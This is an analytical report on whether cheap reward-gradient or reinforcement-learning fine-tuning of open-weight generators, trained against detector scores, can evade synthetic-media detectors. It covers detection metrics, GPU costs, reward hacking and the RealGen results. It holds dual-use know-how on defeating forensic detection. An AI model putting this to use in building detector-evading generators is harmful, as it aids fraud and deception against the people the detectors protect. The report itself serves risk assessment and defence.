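# Cheap Reward-Gradient Fine-Tuning and the Evasion of Synthetic Media Detectors

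## Synthetic media detectors and the claim about fine-tuned generators

Synthetic media are images, audio, video and text that software has made or substantially altered. Most now come from generators, which are models that learn from large collections of existing media to produce new media on request. Much of this output is harmless, but some is used for fraud, sexual abuse and political deception. Platforms, newsrooms and banks therefore run detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a file came from a generator.

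A generator's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download it, run it without supervision and change it. The usual way to change one is fine-tuning, a short further round of training that shifts the weights slightly and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. For example, people fine-tune image generators to copy a drawing style or render a particular face.

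A generator can be fine-tuned without examples to copy, using a reward, which is a score that a program computes for each output. Each training step adjusts the generator's weights to raise that score. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model, and reward gradients, which trace the score's derivative back through the generation process, help reduce the computation needed. The usual rewards measure beauty or fidelity to the prompt, but a detector's score can also serve as the reward, because the method doesn't depend on what the score means. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu et al., 2026) used a detector this way for defense, steering an image generator toward pictures that the detector misjudged and then retraining the detector on them. The worry is that somebody will train a generator to fool a detector without going on to retrain the detector.

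### Three kinds of check

"Detector" can refer to programs that do quite different jobs. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes techniques that check for deliberately placed marks from techniques that examine the content itself.

Forensic classifiers examine the content itself. Most are models trained on labelled examples to recognize traces of generation, such as an odd distribution of fine detail, flicker between video frames, or reflections that are inconsistent with the lighting. They need no cooperation from whoever made the file, but their output is always a statistical guess, and NIST warns that many detectors perform well only on specific generators.

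A watermark detector checks for a hidden signal that the generator, or software around it, added to the pixels, sound or wording. It must be built for the watermarking scheme in use, and it can't identify output from a generator that uses none.

Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Under the industry's C2PA standard, the tool that makes or edits a picture writes the record and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering breaks the signature. But deleting the whole record is easy, and platforms often do it themselves. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular generation tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped those signals afterwards. They labelled 33% of the posts on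 sensitive topics that experts had identified as deepfakes.

The absence of metadata or a watermark proves very little. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that malicious output from open models will carry neither, and they treat forensic classifiers as the main defence against it. Getting rid of metadata doesn't require training a generator, because whoever holds the file can leave it off, and the same is true of watermarks added by separate software. Fine-tuning matters for forensic classifiers and for the watermarks that some developers build into a model's weights.

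### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, formalize detection in the standard way. A detector assigns each item *x* a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is generated. The operator picks a threshold *τ*, and the detector flags the item if *f(x)* ≥ *τ*. The detection rate is the share of generated items that it flags, and the evasion rate is the share that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge a detector from only one of them.

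Plain accuracy is misleading when the test set is unbalanced. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared 36 detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real images, a mix on which a program that always answers "fake" scores 79%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on generated items and the accuracy on genuine ones, so the same program scores 50%. Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, and it does not depend on a threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues found detectors that ranked images well but classified them badly because their makers had set a poor threshold. Measuring evasion at a single threshold can also exaggerate it. If a generator's scores fall from 0.9 to 0.45, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses all of its images, but an operator who can tolerate more false positives could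 lower the threshold to 0.4 and detect them.

What an operator mostly cares about is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and precision depends on how common generated content is in the first place. If *π* is that base rate, then

precision = *π* × detection rate / (*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate).

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 10,000 are generated. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 9,000 of the generated items, but it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only about 48% of its flags are correct, despite its low false-positive rate. If evasive generators push the detection rate down to 40%, correct flags fall to 4,000, wrong flags stay at 9,900, and precision drops to about 29%. The platform then misses 6,000 generated items instead of 1,000, and its reviewers spend most of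 their time on users who uploaded genuine media.

A base rate of 1% is a reasonable guess for a general stream of images, and *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses it too. There, an ensemble of detectors had 9.4 times the false-positive rate of one of its own components, and at 1% its precision was 0.13 against the component's 0.57. Some corners of the internet look very different. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) put synthetic imagery at about 25% of the TikTok search results it sampled in Spain, Germany and Poland, and at 4.9% of the Instagram results. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the arithmetic comes out like this:

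| Base rate | Precision at 90% detection | Precision at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 29% |
| 4.9% | 82% | 67% |
| 25% | 97% | 93% |

Where generated content is common, then, evasion hardly touches the trustworthiness of a flag. It does its damage through the items that nobody flags.

Claims about evasion also depend on the attacker's access to the detector. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, call a setting white-box when the attacker has the detector's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box setting the attacker lacks these, but may or may not be able to submit files and read the verdicts. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot do this with platforms' detectors, reasoning that an outsider usually does not know which detector a platform runs. Transfer is success against a detector other than the one used in training, and a held-out detector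 is one that experimenters set aside to test for transfer.

### How detectors do on content from the open internet

Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on images and video from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Most results on material that has circulated are much lower.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited pictures from news events, misleading posts and advertising, each with evidence of its origin, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten forensic classifiers averaged 58% balanced accuracy at the default threshold, catching 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 12% of the photographs. On the hypothetical platform above, those rates would mean about 2,800 correct flags and 115,000 wrong ones. One classifier that averaged 95% across eight other test sets scored 61%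 on this one.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest, at 79%, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Part of these models' advantage seems to come from world knowledge and context. Kimi-K3 classified a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames as fake partly because the real sign had survived the fire. On the 126 pictures embedded in posts or collages, cropping to the picture alone cut GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate from 62% to 34%. The sample is hard and unusual. It leans toward documented cases and includes small edits to real photographs, which have little to do with fine-tuned generators.

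Detectors have scored higher on other image tests. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used better tuning to get 81% accuracy from a simple open method on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024. The leading commercial product got 82%. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on political deepfakes and found two that exceeded 90% accuracy on images. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a platform runs on millions of posts a day. The detector scored 86% on a public set of highly realistic images.

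How that platform uses its detector matters as much as the score. It adds up results by account and demotes accounts that post a great deal of generated material. Aggregation of this kind blunts partial evasion. If the detection rate falls to 40%, an account with twenty generated pictures still collects about eight flags, whereas an honest account with twenty photographs collects 0.2 on average at a 1% false-positive rate. (That average hides some unlucky accounts, since errors tend to cluster.)

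Detectors appear to do worse on video. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, ran 18 detectors on 10,000 clips after simulating the compression that videos undergo when people repost them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. In a separate test, the detector that had done best at that rate fell from an AUC of 0.93 to nearly 0.5, equivalent to guessing, within five rounds of re-encoding. Performance also drops on real uploads. *AuViRe* (2025) reports an AUC of 99.9% for its video method on academic data and 75.5% on videos from social media.

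There is less evidence on audio, and it is older. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which describes the collection of the same name, reports that the AUC of open detectors dropped by 48% for audio compared with earlier benchmarks, versus 50% for video and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better than open ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

Results for text detectors are mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, and found very low false-positive rates for the plain "AI" verdict. Detectors are less reliable on messier text such as crawled web pages, where *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured false-positive rates above the 1% for which its thresholds had been set. Its method somewhat overstates these rates, but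 the errors clustered by site, as they would if page templates were triggering the detector.

As far as these papers report, nobody had trained the generators in their test sets to evade detection, so the figures are a baseline for judging the effect of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowers a detector's score from 95% to 20% on clean files in a laboratory, but ordinary reposting would have lowered it to 30% anyway, fine-tuning accounts for only the last ten points of the drop.

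### Why a generated file gets through

A detector can miss a generated file for several reasons, and published results do not always keep them apart.

The concern is that someone may train a generator to evade detectors. The change is stored in the weights, so it affects every later output without further effort, and the trainer can share the modified model, or just the small add-on, with people who could not have made it themselves.

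Someone may instead have edited a single finished image. Eddoubi and colleagues study such edits, which an attacker computes for each image and which are often imperceptible. The edits don't change the generator, so its next picture is as detectable as before. They also don't require an open-weight model, so rules about modifying generators would not cover them.

A detector may also fail simply because the generator is new to it. Cao and colleagues note that detectors degrade on generators absent from their training data, and Wang and colleagues find something similar when detectors trained on one style of generation, such as images made from text alone, are tested on images made from another image. This kind of failure involves no intent, and examples from the new generator may be enough to repair the detector. But fine-tuning of any sort produces a slightly new generator, so an experimenter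 who wants to attribute a drop in detection to the reward needs a comparison model that had the same amount of fine-tuning toward an unrelated goal.

### The argument in six premises

The case for worrying about many small actors needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly:

1. Fine-tuning an open-weight generator on a detector's score is cheap enough for individuals and small groups.
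2. It lowers the detection rate by a lot without ruining the output.
3. The gain carries over to the detectors that platforms and others actually use.
4. Watermarks fare no better than forensic classifiers.
5. Defenders cannot recover quickly, whether by retraining their detectors or by restricting access to them.
6. The result adds something to what simpler routes already allow.

The conclusion is that rules aimed at a few large developers would miss the problem, and that regulation has to cover downstream modifiers, the many people and firms who change models released by others.

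These premises are not equally hard to establish. The first half of the second is close to automatic, since training on a score tends to improve the score. It is less certain that the pictures stay usable, because optimisation often raises a score in ways that ruin what it was supposed to measure. The argument seems to depend most on the third premise. A small actor can download an open detector and train against it in white-box conditions, but the detector that screens what the actor posts usually belongs to a platform, and the actor may never see a score from it. If transfer is weak, cheap fine-tuning does not help the actor much. The fourth matters because a watermark that survived fine-tuning would give defenders a check that does not depend on forensic traces.

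The detectors' poor results on circulated content support the second and third premises, because weak detectors are presumably easier to beat, but they weaken the sixth, because a specially trained generator has less room to improve evasion. Detection is also only one factor in whether a fake causes harm. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that even a perfect detector fails to prevent a fraud if the warning comes too late or the victim ignores it. They describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped by asking a question that only the real person could answer.

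## How reward-gradient fine-tuning works and what it costs

Researchers developed reward-gradient fine-tuning to make image generators produce pictures that people like. A generator learns to imitate its training images, good or bad. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists common complaints: the generator draws the wrong number of objects, blurs the picture, or adds violence nobody requested.

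People can't rate every picture during training, so researchers first train a reward model on human judgments. Annotators pick the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that picture the higher score. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) are widely used reward models of this type.

### From noise to a score

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and runs the network repeatedly, each time removing a little noise in a way that fits the prompt, until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight generators, does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands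 into pixels.

Call the weights *θ*, the prompt *c*, the starting noise *z* and the whole chain of steps *G*. The finished picture is then *x* = *G*(*θ*, *c*, *z*), and its reward is *r*(*x*, *c*). Fine-tuning looks for weights that maximize

*J*(*θ*) = E[*r*(*G*(*θ*, *c*, *z*), *c*)],

where E is the average over prompts and starting noise. Because of the averaging, the change has to work for the generator's output in general and not only for one lucky picture.

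### Gradients and reinforcement learning

A reward model is itself a neural network, so a program can compute the derivative of its score with respect to every pixel. Those derivatives indicate which small changes to the picture would raise the score. The generator is differentiable too, so the program can also work out how each weight affects each pixel. The chain rule combines the two:

∂*r*/∂*θ* = ∂*r*/∂*x* · ∂*x*/∂*θ*.

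The resulting reward gradient contains one number per weight. Together, these numbers give the direction and relative size of the weight changes that would raise the score fastest. The optimizer adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, the model makes new pictures, and the process repeats.

Reinforcement learning uses only the scores. DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method from 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision, generates a batch of pictures, and makes the decisions behind the high-scoring ones more likely. If one picture scores 6.1 and another 5.8, the scores indicate which is better but not what made it better, which DDPO can estimate only by averaging over a great many pictures.

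*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) compared its method, DRaFT, with DDPO. DRaFT fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score that runs from 1 to 10, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. DDPO reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures, and the most efficient versions of DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster.

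That ratio is out of date because reinforcement learning has improved a lot. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that newer methods, which separate the optimization from the sampling, can raise rewards substantially faster than step-by-step methods like DDPO. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the newer methods needs up to 50 times fewer training steps than Flow-GRPO, a step-by-step method from 2025. Reinforcement learning also works where gradients are unavailable, for instance when the scoring program runs on somebody else's server. It suits text generators too, because they choose discrete tokens and a derivative can't pass straight through that choice.

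### Fitting the calculation into memory

To compute a gradient, a program works backwards through the calculation that produced the score, using the intermediate values saved from that calculation. Generating a picture in 50 denoising steps means running a large network 50 times, and storing the values from every run takes more memory than most hardware has. DRaFT reduces this memory use in several ways.

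LoRA reduces the number of weights that are trained. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, it freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights. With an inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together have 16,000, or 1.6% as many, and the optimizer only has to store gradients and running averages for those. Multiplying the trained *BA* by a number between 0 and 1 weakens its effect without further training.

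Gradient checkpointing saves memory but requires extra computation. The program stores only the input to each denoising step, discards the values the network computes within the step, and recomputes them during the backward pass.

Truncation follows the gradient through only the last few steps and treats everything earlier as fixed. Clark and colleagues found that this gave better results than following the gradient through the whole process. The unmodified model scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Following the gradient through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, through the last ten to 0.343, and through the last one alone to 0.347.

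Gradients can explode over the long chain because each step multiplies them by some factor, and a factor of just 1.2 compounds to about 9,100 over 50 steps. The short chain avoids this and still works well, since the network uses the same weights at every step and what it learns at the last step carries over to the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues found that the add-on had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially.

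### How the main methods differ

ReFL, AlignProp, DRaFT and Deep Reward Tuning have the same objective and differ mainly in which part of the generation process the gradient passes through.

ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the finished picture from there in a single step, and scores the prediction with a reward model. The gradient passes through that single step, which takes little compute, but the reward model scores an estimate instead of the picture a user would get. AlignProp instead sends the gradient back through the sampling steps themselves, as does the basic version of DRaFT.

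DRaFT's low-variance variant, DRaFT-LV, generates an image, makes several copies with a little fresh noise added to each, and combines the gradients from the last denoising step on each copy. With two extra copies, it learned about twice as fast as either one-step DRaFT or ReFL, and used roughly 10% more computation than one-step DRaFT.

Deep Reward Tuning, or DRTune, can train the early steps without the long chain of gradient calculations. It blocks the gradient from passing through the network's input at each step, so the link between neighbouring steps reduces to multiplication by a known number. The program can then train on a handful of steps spread across the whole process. Cao and colleagues chose this method for PROBE, their system for retraining detectors.

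### What has changed since 2023

Newer methods work on bigger generators and do less of the backward calculation. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, generate a picture without tracking gradients, store the intermediate steps, and then rerun a few selected steps with tracking on. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected steps, not the total number. They fine-tuned generators with 9 and 12 billion parameters this way. They also changed ReFL and DRTune to score the actual picture instead of an estimate, and both improved on all five quality measures.

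The older methods still perform fairly well in those experiments. On the 12-billion-parameter generator, ReFL, a method from 2023, raised the HPSv2.1 score by 0.091, about four-fifths of the 0.112 gain from the best new variant.

The larger change is in the amount of computation. SERF, a method from Passaro and colleagues, avoids the backward pass through the sampling steps. It generates a picture and computes the reward's gradient with respect to that picture once. It then adds fresh noise to the picture at various levels and trains the generator to shift its usual prediction at each level in the direction of the gradient. This is an approximation, because a change to a noisy picture doesn't carry over unchanged to the finished one, but it worked well in their tests. SERF fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in roughly three GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for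 an hour). Adjoint Matching, a more exact method from 2025, needed about 13 times as long for a comparable improvement.

Researchers have also extended reward gradients to video. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VADER, which applies DRaFT's truncation to video generators, and T2V-Turbo, which uses generators that produce a clip in one step, so there is no chain of sampling steps to backpropagate through.

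### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a generator raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. In the animal experiment, DRaFT's pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. This can happen because *J*(*θ*) doesn't reward variety. If one kind of picture scores 8 and all the others score 7, the generator maximizes *J*(*θ*) by producing only the first kind.

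Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by randomly disabling most of the reward model during training, but it still happened. Adding a bonus for variety produced overly stylized pictures. Turning down the LoRA add-on after training worked best against overfitting to the reward, although it lowers the score somewhat. Other rewards produced stranger failures. For example, when they pushed too hard for pictures that compress badly, the generator filled them with fine texture and drew an octopus with too many arms.

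A common precaution is to penalize the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. With one standard form of the penalty, the ideal result is a generator that produces each picture with probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) · exp(*βr*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the original probability and *β* sets the strength of the reward. High-scoring pictures become more common, but no picture that the original model could produce disappears entirely. Real training only approximates this ideal. Passaro and colleagues compared methods at roughly the same PickScore and measured how much pictures from the same prompt differed from one another. The original model scored 0.128 on this measure, SERF 0.095 and DRaFT-LV 0.063, so even the gentler method lost a quarter of the variety.

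In 2026 Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, likened reward hacking to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier badly wrong. They define a reward's sharpness as

*S* = E[*r*(*x*) − min *r*(*x* + *ε*)],

where the minimum covers all changes *ε* below a small fixed size. A large *S* means that the score depends on details a person would hardly notice. As they fine-tuned a generator on HPSv2, rising sharpness went along with worse scores from two other reward models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Their remedy is to train on an approximation of the worst score in the neighbourhood of each picture, and to perturb the generator's weights in a similar way. It improved ReFL, DRaFT-LV, AlignProp and DRTune. AlignProp benefited most: on one test set, its score from a reward model that it hadn't trained on rose from 0.03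 to 0.53. These are mostly scores from other reward models, which have flaws of their own, although a small study with 17 human raters supplemented them.

Reward hacking is usually a problem, but it can help a person who trains a generator to evade a detector. A fake that passes because of a quirk in the detector is a success, as long as the picture still convinces people. In a harmless version of this experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, as one would expect if the classifier relied on texture.

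The drawbacks for the trainer are damaged pictures, repetitive output and dependence on one detector's quirks. DRaFT's results hint at the last of these. One-step DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when it trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when it trained on PickScore, even though both reward models started from the same vision model. This is only an analogy, because preference scores aren't detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain against one detector will carry over to all the others.

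### What a run costs

Cao and colleagues give the most relevant figure, because they used a detector's score as the reward. Exploring the detector's weak spots and generating 20,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 25 GPU-hours on Nvidia A800s. Ordinarily, generating that many pictures takes about 20 GPU-hours, so the optimization added only about 5. A newcomer would still need about 25, because the training requires generating the pictures.

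The price of a GPU-hour varies with the processor and the provider, so the table uses assumed rates of $2 and $10 for illustration. It counts Google's TPUs, which Clark and colleagues used, as GPUs.

| Run | Generator | Chip-hours | At $2 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, small | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 6 | $12 | $60 |
| Clark and colleagues, large | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 128 | $256 | $1,280 |
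| Cao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 25 | $50 | $250 |
| Cao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30 | $60 | $300 |
| Passaro and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | about 3 | $6 | $30 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the chips differ in speed and the runs had different goals. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact price of a GPU-hour, which would have to be $40 for the 25-hour run to cost $1,000.

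The total cost is usually higher than that of a single successful run, because people rarely get the settings right the first time. Passaro and colleagues tried five reward strengths for each reward, which comes to about 15 GPU-hours at three hours a run. Checking the results also takes computing. They report that a run generated 19,200 pictures for training and 96,000 for evaluation, although someone who needed less evidence could generate far fewer. If a beginner needed twenty attempts at 25 GPU-hours each, the total would be 500 GPU-hours, or $1,000 to $5,000 at the assumed rates, which an individual could afford. Fine-tuning video generators or the largest image generators would cost more.

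Fine-tuning also has to be done only once. By contrast, when Clark and colleagues tested a method that optimizes each picture separately, it made generation about 60 times slower.

The first premise of the argument therefore looks right about computing for ordinary image generators. A small actor needs more than computing, but data is hardly an obstacle, because this kind of training requires prompts, not example pictures, and the style that DRaFT learned from 45 animal prompts carried over to other subjects.

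Skill is more of a barrier, though probably a shrinking one. Several of these research groups have published their code, and Clark and colleagues say they added checkpointing with one line. Tuning is harder. Passaro and colleagues chose a reward strength for HPSv2.1 that was 24 times the one they chose for PickScore, so settings that work for one reward may be useless for another, and a detector's score would need its own search. Training can also fail midway, as when Wang, Niu and colleagues saw the reward collapse during a run of one earlier method.

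Access to a detector is the hardest requirement to meet. Computing reward gradients requires the detector's weights, which are easy to get for open detectors. Cao and colleagues compared their system with eight others and used officially released weights for six. If a platform keeps its detector private, outsiders can't compute the gradients. Reinforcement learning could in principle use only the detector's scores, but it would take tens of thousands of queries, which are trivial to run on one's own machine but would be conspicuous on somebody else's service.

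## Experiments that train generators on a detector's score

Fine-tuning a generator is only useful for evading detection if it lowers the detection rate a lot and leaves the output usable. Few researchers have tested this directly. The fullest test on images comes from a group that used detectors to make generated photographs more convincing.

### RealGen

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common complaint that image generators give people overly smooth skin and an oily shine. Training on human preference scores doesn't fix this, because a candid snapshot can look entirely real and still score badly for beauty. The group reasoned that a more realistic picture should be harder for a detector to flag, so a detector's estimate that a picture is real could serve as a measure of realism.

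The experiment fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator, on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The reward combined three scores. One came from a detector built on a multimodal language model, which looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin or malformed hands. Another came from a detector of fainter traces in a picture's noise and fine detail. The third measured how well the picture matched the prompt, so that the generator couldn't gain realism by ignoring the prompt.

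The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the program generates a group of pictures, scores them, and compares each score *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*).

Training makes pictures with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and pictures with a negative one less likely. A one-day run on eight GPUs would cost $384 to $1,920 at $2 to $10 per GPU-hour, which is more than the cheapest reward-gradient runs but still affordable for a small group.

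For testing, Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 captioned photographs and had each generator make pictures from the captions. Each detector score in the table is the average probability, in percent, that the detector gave to a picture being real. Two of the checks, Effort and GPT-5, played no part in the reward. Effort is a separate forensic classifier. GPT-5 chose the more realistic of a generated picture and a photograph with similar content, so a win rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

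| Measure | Original FLUX.1-dev | After detector training | With prompt rewriting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-flaw detector (in the reward) | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| Hidden-trace detector (in the reward) | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort (held out) | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Win rate against photographs | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| HPSv3, a human preference score | 13.6 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

The last column adds a language model that expands the user's prompt, which the group trained on the same reward.

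The training did not ruin the pictures by the usual measures. Without prompt rewriting, HPSv3 and PickScore barely changed, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. Rewriting lowered both preference scores, but that may only be because the preference models score polished pictures higher, since GPT-5 rated the pictures made with rewriting the most realistic of all.

How many more pictures would have got past a detector is harder to determine, because an average probability is not an evasion rate. Suppose a detector flags any picture to which it assigns less than a 50% chance of being real, and let *m* be the average "real" score as a fraction. The evasion rate then lies between 2*m* − 1 and 2*m*, and can't be below 0 or above 1. For Effort after training, *m* is 0.317, so the evasion rate could be anywhere from 0 to 63%. If the scores are close to 0 or 1, as detector scores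 often are, the rate would be near 32%. For the visible-flaw detector, at least 41% of the pictures must have passed.

Changing the prompts moved the hidden-trace detector's scores by more than the training had. On a different set of photographic prompts, the trained generator scored 56.9 instead of 37.9, and FLUX-Pro, a related generator without this training, scored 40.1 instead of 21.6.

Fine-tuning of any kind makes a generator slightly unfamiliar to a detector, and that alone might have raised the scores. But Ye and colleagues also trained versions of FLUX.1-dev on two preference rewards, and the scores fell. Training on PickScore lowered the Effort score from 14.9 to 12.8, and training on HPSv2.1 lowered it to 11.5. The detector reward therefore seems to have raised the scores in a way that ordinary reward training doesn't.

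The group fine-tuned the generator conventionally, mostly on real photographs, before starting reinforcement learning. The comparison accounts for this only if the preference-trained versions went through the same stage. Otherwise, some of the difference in results is due to the photographs.

### General realism or reward hacking

Ye and colleagues conclude that their generator learned realism in general and did not just overfit to the detectors in its reward. The scores from Effort and GPT-5 support this conclusion, since reward hacking usually makes the training score diverge from independent measures.

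Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found such a gap when they trained an image generator on rewards for human preference and for matching the prompt. Training on each reward improved the measures closest to it and worsened others. Under every reward, the pictures also developed structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The reward models barely detected these faults. In pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without, HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher only 53% of the time.

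As a remedy, Hong and colleagues used about 200 example pictures to build a reward much like a detector, in which a multimodal model judges whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward scored the clean picture higher 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference reward raised the generator's realism score on one benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58. This makes it quite plausible that training on the visible-flaw detector's score improved RealGen's pictures, because that detector penalizes the kind of fault that preference models overlook.

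The Effort result is harder to explain by realism. If Effort measured how real a picture looks, generators that beat photographs more often should score higher on it. Across the 13 other generators that Ye and colleagues tested, the correlation between score and win rate against photographs works out to only 0.12 for Effort, compared with 0.72 for the visible-flaw detector. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which had no part in the detector training, scored 75.6 on the visible-flaw detector, higher than RealGen, and won 34% of its contests with photographs. Its Effort score was 5.7, the lowest of any generator in the study.

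Among the four other FLUX models, however, Effort scores and win rates against photographs tend to rise together, so realism may lift the Effort score within one family of generators even if it doesn't across families. SRPO, a generator that other researchers had tuned for human preference and realism, scored 24.7 on Effort and won 41% of its comparisons with photographs, not far behind RealGen.

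The evidence may be too weak to support even a guess, but it suggests that training generators on a detector's score both removed visible flaws and weakened hidden traces that several detectors rely on.

Either change helps someone evade detection. A defender can look for new hidden traces but can't use visible flaws that the generator no longer makes. The evasion was also incomplete, since Effort still gave the average picture less than a one-in-three probability of being real.

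### Training the judge along with the generator

RealGen's detectors stayed fixed during training. A generator trained on a fixed reward can keep exploiting any flaw it finds. Some researchers therefore update the reward model during training, so that it learns to give lower scores to outputs that exploit the latest flaw. The idea goes back to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a model that judges its output train against each other.

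In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with a reward model that they updated during training. Whenever the generator's pictures began to outscore a set of high-quality reference pictures, they retrained the reward model to tell the two apart. PickScore rose from 21.70 before training to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 reached with a fixed reward, but human evaluators preferred the image quality of the jointly trained version in 70% of comparisons. Some of the reward model's bias remained, and training on PickScore still lowered image quality somewhat relative to the original model.

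The experiment provides little evidence about detection. Mao and colleagues did not test a forensic classifier. Their reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so their reward model was learning to distinguish one generator's pictures from another's rather than generated pictures from photographs.

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) show how badly a fixed reward can fail on video. They trained a video generator using reward gradients from a frozen model that scores quality. Over 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the frozen model rated generated clips above real ones. In a run without an extra term to keep the generator close to real video, the clips began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100.

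Two runs that updated the reward model without further constraints also lost most of their motion. The full method, which also ties the generator to real clips, raised the motion score to 87 and the average across six quality measures from 81.4 to 84.1, but image quality stayed below its starting point.

Su and colleagues also explain why a model that distinguishes real videos from generated ones makes a risky reward. Such a model can succeed by relying on artifacts that people don't perceive, and it then pushes the generator toward output that resembles real video in some arbitrary respect without being good. To counter this, they trained their reward model on real but poor videos as well, so that it had to learn quality too. A forensic classifier's training doesn't require it to learn quality, because it has to classify bad photographs as real too.

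Somebody who downloads a detector and trains against it has a fixed reward, so these failures are relevant to the second premise. However, they may overstate the danger to the generator's output. The frozen model in the video experiment took the generator's compressed internal representation as input, whereas forensic classifiers normally take finished files. Su and colleagues attribute the speed of the collapse to the use of that internal representation.

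### Text generators

Reward gradients are hard to use on text because text is made of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. If a small change in the weights shifts the probability of "large" from 0.60 to 0.61 and that of "big" from 0.40 to 0.39, the text still contains one word or the other, and a detector's score for that text stays the same. The derivative is therefore zero and gives no direction for improvement.

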